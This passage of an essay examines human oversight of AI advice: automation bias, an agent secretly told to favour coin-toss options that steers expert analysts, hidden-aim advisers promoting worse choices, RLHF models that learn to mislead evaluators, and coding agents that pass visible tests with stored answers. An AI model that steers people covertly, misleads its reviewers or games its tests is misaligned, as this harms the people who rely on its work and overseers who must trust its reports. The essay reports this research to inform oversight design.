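They could have counted the disagreements, though. On the same assumptions, the doctor and a working AI should disagree about roughly two recordings in ten. If the AI is always wrong, they disagree whenever the doctor is right, which is eight times in ten. A working AI would produce eight or more disagreements in a set of ten recordings only about once in 5,500 sets. A doctor busy listening is unlikely to keep count, but a computer could if the doctor entered an answer before the recommendation appeared.

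### When it helps to judge first

Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves before they take a system's advice. The researchers expected it to help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52 per cent, close to chance, and the others scored 65 per cent. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but comparing them in the last block alone gives p of about 0.09, so the experiment is weak evidence that judging first reduces accuracy.

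The accuracy of the first, unaided answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even when the sounds and pictures no longer matched. Participants often had the right answer and then abandoned it. As the AI got worse, they lost confidence in their first answers before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves.

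Earlier studies were more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting, or asking for it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most.

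In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who had already given a provisional reading agreed less often with an AI, whether or not the AI was right.

These results may differ because participants were not equally sure of their first answers. Most adults have some idea which foods are high in carbohydrates. Schlicker's participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average, and only a sixth had used digital heart recordings before. Giving a first answer does little to protect people from accepting a wrong recommendation if they doubt that answer, particularly when the recommendation comes from a system with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent.

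The studies also measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong advice, whereas Schlicker and colleagues counted all correct answers, including those given when the AI was right. If judging first makes people less willing to follow both right and wrong advice, the errors it prevents and the errors it causes could cancel out. That doesn't explain the result in the last block, where the AI was never right and following it less would always have helped. With only 24 people in each group, chance may have contributed to that result.

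Schlicker and colleagues let the same doctor settle each disagreement. A hospital could instead record the doctor's first answer and, if it differs from the AI's, play the recording to a colleague who has seen neither answer. With a working AI, this would require a second listener for about two recordings in ten. Judging first may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, as the researchers point out, although it takes more time.

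### A coin toss for each choice

A heart sound is either normal or abnormal, so researchers can count mistakes. In many professional decisions, two competent people can make different choices without either being wrong, so there is no ground truth. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

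Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what. Each analyst used the coding agent Claude Code for about an hour to evaluate a farm advisory service at a fictional cooperative called Greenfields. The board wanted to keep the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but it had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices before they could estimate the gain:

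- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences) or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences
- whether to estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more

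The fifth decision was whether to recommend rolling the service out to everyone or discontinuing it. For each analyst and each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's position in advance.

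Agreement with an ordinary agent is weak evidence of influence, because the analyst and the agent might both have preferred yield per hectare from the start. When the coin toss sets the agent's preference, agreement would average 50 per cent if the agent had no influence.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Put another way, an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative (p < 0.001). The two figures express the same result. If a is the share who choose an option when the agent favours it and b is the share who choose it when the agent opposes it, then average agreement is

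(a + (1 − b)) / 2 = ½ + (a − b) / 2 = 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86.

Already having an opinion only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. Analysts who had taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7 per cent when it agreed. Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

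The agent directly influenced the final recommendation much less. When it favoured an option, analysts were only 17 percentage points more likely to recommend it, and chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.069). But the agent had already influenced the number that the recommendation depended on. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four coin-toss preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

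Suppose, for example, that the advice raises a farm's yield per hectare by 6 per cent and its operating cost per hectare by 4 per cent. Yield per dollar rises by 1.06 / 1.04 − 1 = 1.9 per cent. With a threshold of 3 per cent, the analyst would recommend keeping the service if the measure is yield per hectare and ending it if the measure is yield per dollar. An agent could therefore change the recommendation by influencing the choice of measure, without mentioning the recommendation.

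Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

These analysts' explanations are a poor guide to how much they relied on the AI agent. Leaving it out was not necessarily dishonest, because they might have been persuaded by good arguments and adopted them as their own reasons. The Transmitter describes a similar pattern without any AI. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued properties after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced them as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

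### How far the result applies

The agent in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial had hidden instructions to argue for a randomly chosen side, which most agents do not have. The trial therefore shows how much an agent can influence an analyst when it argues for one option, not how often agents do so in ordinary work. It used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

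When the researchers ran an agent without hidden instructions on the same task, it still chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If 100 cooperatives relied on that agent, about 91 might receive analyses based on those five options. Their boards could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, when it would come from one model's tendency to favour certain options.

AI analysts can vary more than this. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) built a set of them that reproduced the variety of analyses seen among independent human teams. Greenfields could use a similar method to find out how much its answer depends on the four choices. With two options for each choice, there are 16 combinations, and an agent could run them all. If nine passed the board's threshold and seven did not, the board would learn more than it would from any single result.

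### When both options are defensible

The analysts may have done nothing wrong, since both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. An analyst with no opinion about how to weight the farms loses little by accepting a sensible suggestion, and can spend the time saved checking the code.

The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports that serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55 per cent of the analyses done without it and 6 per cent of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. But the comparison group had only 11 people, so the percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), those 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation.

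These points justify accepting help, but not hiding a choice from the people who asked for the analysis. Greenfields should care about yield per hectare if it is short of land, but more about yield per dollar if it is short of money. The board knows which applies, so an analyst who notices the choice can ask. If the analyst adopts the agent's preference without noticing, the board will see one percentage and no sign that the other measure would have reversed the recommendation.

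People can also follow an adviser towards a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 87 per cent of people whose adviser had only the hidden aim still called it helpful, compared with 98 per cent for the neutral adviser. Asking users whether the advice was helpful would therefore have done little to reveal the hidden aim.

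In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals completed the same data science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of it. The sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate, so the study cannot show that delegation caused the invalid solutions.

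### Asking for the person's view and arguing both sides

In the Greenfields trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77 per cent of the decisions. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues think the agent gained its influence by "making the case for only one option". They suggest that agents could ask for the person's opinion first, or present the best argument for each option.

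If an analyst states an opinion first and the agent can read it, the agent may choose an analysis that supports it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents that were given a belief about the result before analysing data tended to select final analyses that matched the belief, even though nobody had asked them to reach a particular conclusion. An analyst who wants an independent check should therefore write the opinion down where the agent cannot see it.

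A more exact question also leaves the agent less room to follow a belief. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) compared prompts framed to agree with prior beliefs about an exposure and a disease with prompts framed to oppose them. GLM-5.2's conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between the two framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which causal effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also stated that two of the variables, follow-up visits and medication use, came after the exposure. At Greenfields, the equivalent would be for the board to define productivity before anyone opens the data.

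In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) recommends giving the agent standing instructions to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This is easy to try, but the analyst still has to read the explanation and take the alternative seriously.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a more radical change to the software's role. His "evaluative AI" gives no recommendation. The person names the options worth considering, and the software presents evidence for and against each. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the doctor might ask about a full dose of blood thinner, a lower dose, or none. The software would show how each option affects her risk of stroke and bleeding, and the doctor would decide.

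If the software presents evidence without a recommendation, the doctor has nothing to approve automatically and stays involved in the reasoning from the start. But the doctor has to think of the right options, and weighing the evidence takes longer than reading a single answer. An insurer with 72 seconds for each claim could not work this way. The software can still influence the decision through the evidence it selects. If it misses last week's kidney test, the test will be missing from the evidence on every option.

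In his paper, Miller argues for the design but does not measure how well it works. In the closest test so far, by Recchia and colleagues, seeing arguments for both answers did not clearly help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Turning down good advice

Reviewers can also reject recommendations that are right. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, with pay depending on accuracy. People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person.

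The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, depending on which errors they see. Dietvorst's participants saw the model make mistakes. The analysts at Greenfields never saw the agent proved wrong, because their choices had no ground truth, and the doctors listening to heart sounds weren't given the correct answers. This may be why so few of the analysts and doctors turned against the AI.

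In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists did not benefit on average from an AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Assuming independence makes a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees but relies on the same evidence. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even before anyone looks at an X-ray, and the radiologist's reading or the AI's alone would raise them to 3 to 1. If the readings are independent, together they raise the odds to 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If both depend entirely on the same shadow, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

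Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes.

A trial that Sánchez cites suggests that doctors can miss much of the help a model could give. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The physicians may have rejected good answers or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

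Warning reviewers to be sceptical can do more harm than good. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are correct. If a warning leads reviewers to reject an extra 5 per cent at random, they will reject about 48 more correct recommendations and only two or three more wrong ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

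### What repeated use does to reviewers

Most experiments on automation bias last an hour or two, but a reviewer may use the same system every day for years. Approval fatigue can set in much sooner with AI agents, which may ask permission for every file they change or command they run. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that when a task involves dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests.

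In a typical session from Anthropic's coding study, a user who had to approve each action would get about 40 requests. If one action in 500 is harmful, someone who runs one session each working day will see a harmful request about once every two and a half weeks, after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

Claude Code's Plan Mode replaces these requests with one. The agent sets out its plan, and the user can edit and approve it before anything happens. This focuses the user on the overall approach, where Anthropic finds people usually most want to exercise judgement. But a user can approve a good plan that the agent then carries out badly, as happened with the aquarium prices. A firm could ask for approval of the plan and again before any irreversible action.

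Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The best-known evidence from medicine comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

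Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards, when working without it. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the lower detection rate. The study was observational, with no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have lowered the rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, and tired doctors might miss more. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to get used to waiting for the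 software to mark something.

Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients elsewhere, in which similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If a clinic gained 14 points with the software and lost 6 without it, its patients would still be better off on average as long as the software was usually running. The patients at risk would be those who came in when the software was down, and those with adenomas that it failed to mark and a less practised doctor no longer spotted.

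## How a wide search finds errors that reviewers miss

In the mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong. In ordinary use, the search can select wrong suggestions, since some candidates score best only because the software has misjudged them. A check that catches most errors in ordinary suggestions can therefore miss an error in one that scored best among many candidates.

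Suppose a driver at the depot may work 480 minutes a day, and every available route really takes 485. The program's time estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The dispatcher approves a route if its estimate is below 480. This check works well for a route picked at random, because only about one estimate in ten falls that low. But if the program compares 100 of these routes and shows the dispatcher the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate will almost always be below 480, typically about 475. The dispatcher then approves the route, and the driver works five minutes over the limit.

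This isn't automation bias. The dispatcher applied a sensible check correctly, and more care in reading the screen would have made no difference.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too high.

The proof is short. Each option has a true value v, and the program's estimate of it is v + e, where the error e averages zero. Let b be the option that is really best, and c the one the program chooses. The program chose c because no estimate was higher, so

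v_c + e_c ≥ v_b + e_b.

Over many repetitions, e_b averages zero because which option is b doesn't depend on the errors, so the right-hand side of the inequality averages v_b. The chosen option can't be better than the best one, so v_c averages at most v_b. For the inequality to hold, e_c must therefore average at least zero. If errors sometimes change the choice, e_c averages more than zero.

If all the options are equally good, the program simply picks the largest error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one of them falls below x. The chance that all N of them do is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. For 100 options this chance reaches one half at x = 2.46, and the average of the largest error is slightly higher:

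| Options compared | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

At the depot, the ten-minute difference between 475 and 485 is 2.5 standard deviations of 4 minutes each. The overestimate grows slowly as candidates are added, so most of it comes from the first hundred. The table also assumes independent errors. Routes that share most of their roads share most of their errors, so comparing 1,000 near-identical routes would produce a smaller overestimate.

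Real differences between the options also reduce the overestimate, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation of three options. The expected overestimate is 0.85 if the three are equally good, and 0.54 if their true values lie one standard deviation apart (the original paper gave 0.22). At three standard deviations apart, the program picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and the overestimate almost disappears.

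*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that a choice can be sound even if its estimate is too optimistic. The dispatcher's 100 routes were all equally long, so choosing this one was no worse than choosing any other. The harm came from using its estimate to judge whether the driver would stay within the law.

Selection can also work against the option that people understand best. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder who knows exactly what it is worth wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same arithmetic, if a hospital's software compared ten equally good treatments and had an exact figure for only one, that treatment would almost never rank first, and the doctor would usually see one with weaker evidence.

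### Wrong answers that pass a test

Many checks return only a pass or a fail. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1 per cent of wrong answers. That sounds strict, and a single wrong answer has a 99 per cent chance of failing. But if a program produces 100 wrong answers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent.

For 1,000 wrong answers it is above 99.99 per cent.

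Usually some of the candidates are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this case. Suppose each of N candidates is right with probability p, the test passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the program submits a passing candidate at random. It then submits a right answer with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p).

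The first factor is the share of passing answers that are right, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes. Generating more candidates raises only the second.

Suppose a test passes every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If the program solves a problem half the time, 99 per cent of the answers that pass are right, but this falls to about half if it solves the problem one time in 100. With 100 candidates for this harder problem, at least one is right 63 per cent of the time, but the program submits a right answer only 44 per cent of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it almost certainly has a right answer but still submits a wrong one about half the time. A reviewer who learned to trust the test on easy problems would trust it far too much on hard ones.

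In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics answers that had passed an automatic check. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed, and AI judges underestimated that share.

Iyengar's own data come from published collections of model answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model's candidates included a right answer 98 per cent of the time, but the most common answer was right only about 43 per cent of the time. On another set, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so adding more AI critics would not have removed them. Iyengar also confirmed an earlier finding that wrong programs pass tests more often when they come from a more capable model. A firm that measured its test's error rate with last year's model should therefore measure it again.

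### Systems trained on approval

This can happen even if the software has learned nothing about its reviewers. The route program could show the same misleading estimate to a dispatcher who had never used it. Training on approval adds a separate problem, because it changes which candidates the system produces.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell certain wrong answers from right ones, the training rewards both equally. The model can then improve its ratings by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate.

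*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with two small language models. One answered questions about long stories, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to read the model's argument, consult the story and decide which of two answers was right. The other wrote programs, and ten evaluators, all students, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

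The researchers trained the story model in two ways. One used ratings predicted from general preferences on a public chatbot site, and the other used ratings predicted from judgements about similar story questions. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
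|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements on similar questions | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval of those programs. The programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote but failed most of the full set of tests. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

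Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of examples. The model that predicted ratings was not given the story, so it could judge an argument only by how plausible it sounded. After Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the predicted ratings rose too.

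The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on those problems. The original researchers argued, in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such cuts are common in training software. They said they had withheld the story to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long article.

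Given the critique, the 2024 results are a poor guide to ordinary training, since a competent developer would let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, though, and similar conditions could plausibly arise in decision support. An insurer might train its software on approvals from reviewers who had 72 seconds per claim and never opened the patient's file. Neither the software nor the reviewers would have enough information to determine the right answer, much as in the story experiment.

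### Code that passes its tests without solving the task

Newer evidence comes from programming, where researchers can hold back some tests and use them as ground truth. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent had a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then used those features together, as a real user would.

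The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its commands worked separately but not together. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for weaker models and longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

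One search, for a compiler, replaced a working program with a useless one:

| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A table of stored answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |

The search kept the second candidate because it ranked candidates by visible tests alone. A reviewer who saw only the winner and its score would have thought the compiler was nearly finished and would not have known that a better candidate existed.

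Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", but deliberate tricks like the stored answers were rare. Most failures came from parts that did not work together, which may only mean that combining features is harder than building each one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes wrong programs that pass because the tests cover too little from those that pass because the agent exploits a leak, for example by copying the official solution from the internet. Better coverage helps with the first problem, but the second requires closing the leak.

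Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

Weak tests have also distorted well-known benchmarks. Jarmak recounts that researchers who strengthened the tests for SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, found 345 patches that had wrongly passed the old tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the original software to review 296 AI-written patches, along with human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers did not know which were which, and they accepted 68 per cent of the human patches. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected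 about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

Some of these patches were rejected only for untidy code, but others broke something else or failed to fix the original problem. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure of one half is probably too pessimistic for current agents working with a reviewer.

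### What each remedy costs

**Shrinking the estimate.** If the depot knows how far past estimates missed the real driving times, it can correct the winning estimate. Suppose the true times of the available routes now vary around 485 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, and the estimates still have errors of 4. The estimates then vary with a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Only 9/25, or 36 per cent, of their variance reflects real differences between routes. The best of 100 routes will look about 12.5 minutes faster than average, at 472.5 minutes. The depot should believe only 36 per cent of that advantage:

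485 − 0.36 × 12.5 = 480.5 minutes.

The corrected figure shows that the route will probably break the 480-minute limit.

Shrinking can also change which route is the best choice. Suppose one route is so familiar that its estimate has an error of only 1 minute. Real differences then account for 9/10 of the variance. If the program estimates that this route takes 479 minutes, the corrected figure is 485 − 0.9 × 6 = 479.6. This route is the better choice, even though its original estimate was 6.5 minutes slower than the winner's.

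The correction requires records of both estimates and outcomes, which many organisations don't have. Nobody knows how long the rejected routes would have taken, so the depot would have to drive some of them to learn how much routes actually differ. The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. If the program is usually accurate but occasionally wrong by an hour, a route that looks astonishingly fast is probably the result of one of those large errors, and the formula would correct its estimate too little.

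The dispatcher could instead ask a second, independent map service about the winning route only. The second estimate played no part in the selection, so its error averages zero. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used the same principle to check whether an automatic search for better AI instructions had discarded a better candidate than the one it kept. Across 12 searches, picking the best discarded candidate on test data made it look better than it was. When the researchers picked it on one half of the data and scored it on the other, its average advantage over the kept candidate was −0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the search had discarded nothing of value.

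A fresh check uses data that could have improved the search, and it is fresh only the first time it is used. Suppose the dispatcher rejects each route that fails the second estimate and asks for another. The second estimate is then part of the search. If the second service is as accurate as the first and every route really takes 485 minutes, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of the first ten routes will pass.

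New data may not help if the search exploits a fault in the model behind the estimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts well overall but recommends a treatment on which it has almost no data. The predicted benefit is large and the real benefit is zero, even though the analysts used randomised data and separate samples for choosing the treatment and scoring it. A hospital in this position would have to run a proper trial of the treatment on patients to find out.

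**Trying fewer candidates.** A smaller search produces a smaller overestimate, but it also finds fewer good options. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a paper on robots that choose among possible actions, divides the result into the most that a perfect chooser could gain and the part that an imperfect chooser loses. For routes whose true times vary by 3 minutes and whose estimates have errors of 4, the average savings compared with a typical route are:

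| Routes compared | Saving the program reports | Real saving | Saving from the truly fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 min | 2.8 min | 4.6 min |
| 100 | 12.5 min | 4.5 min | 7.5 min |
| 1,000 | 16.2 min | 5.8 min | 9.7 min |

The real saving keeps growing as the search widens, so cutting the search from 1,000 routes to ten would reduce that saving by three minutes a day. The depot would do better to search widely and correct the estimate. That advice depends on the errors behaving as they do here. They behaved differently in the compiler search, where searching longer for a high score lowered the real result from 43 per cent to zero.

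A limit on the number of candidates makes more sense when wrong answers do serious harm. Suppose that on the earlier hard problem, where half of all passing answers are wrong, a right answer earns a firm $100 and a wrong one costs it $500. The firm loses about $172 on average if it generates 100 candidates and about $36 if it generates ten, so it should give the problem to a person instead. A practical rule would be to stop after a few failures, since repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard.

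If the system reports how many candidates it tried, a reviewer who also knows the usual size of the errors can estimate how much of the winner's score is due to luck. For a pass-or-fail test, the reviewer can use the number to work out how strict the test must be. If there are 100 wrong answers, each must have only a 0.01 per cent chance of passing to keep the chance of any false pass at about 1 per cent. A test that strict is hard to build and may also reject good answers.

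The count has to include attempts that the software made one at a time and discarded. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a system that tests a single change and keeps it only if the measured effect is positive. Suppose the change makes things worse by one point, and the measurement has a standard deviation of one point. The system will keep the change about one time in six, and when it does, the measurement will be too high by 1.53 points on average, so the harmful change will look like an improvement of about half a point. A reviewer who isn't told about the rejected changes has no reason to doubt the reported improvement.

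Reporting the number of candidates takes little work if the software already logs them, but the number can be misleading. A thousand small variations on one route are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent tries, and a single agent may consider and drop many ideas without recording any of them as a candidate.

### Why an exact check holds up

An exact check against a correct specification never passes a wrong answer, so f is zero. The chance that at least one of N wrong answers passes is then 1 − 1ᴺ = 0, however large N is. In the example of the van's pallets, a program could try every possible pair of multipliers and never find one that proves a false limit on earnings. Reviewers of the Riemann proof likewise did not need to know how many failed attempts came before it.

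If the specification is faulty or the checker has a bug, f rises above zero and a wide search may find the flaw. Estimates in the input can also cause errors. For the tour of the Korean bars, a search for the lowest total favours pairs of bars whose walking time the routing software underestimated. If the estimates are right on average, anyone who walks the tour should expect it to take longer than the proven minimum.

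## What the law asks of human reviewers, and how their performance is tested

Where no exact check exists, lawmakers have usually required a person to oversee the software. The main examples are the EU's AI Act, its data protection law, US rules on medical software and a US military directive on weapons. None of them sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

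### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires providers, the firms that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

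- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- override or disregard the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since wrong advice can mislead even physicians who have studied AI literacy. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, which is more demanding, but it gives no way to measure effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

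Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. A firm whose reviewers spent 1.2 seconds on each case, as Cigna's doctors did, would struggle to call that effective oversight, but a court would have to decide how much time is enough.

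The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two officers each wrongly confirm one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm 4 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred photograph, the figure rises to 12 per cent.

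The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because these are some of the most obvious uses of face recognition.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring program from 2026 for years without meeting Article 14. Public authorities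 and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design of their systems hasn't changed.

### A credit score as a decision

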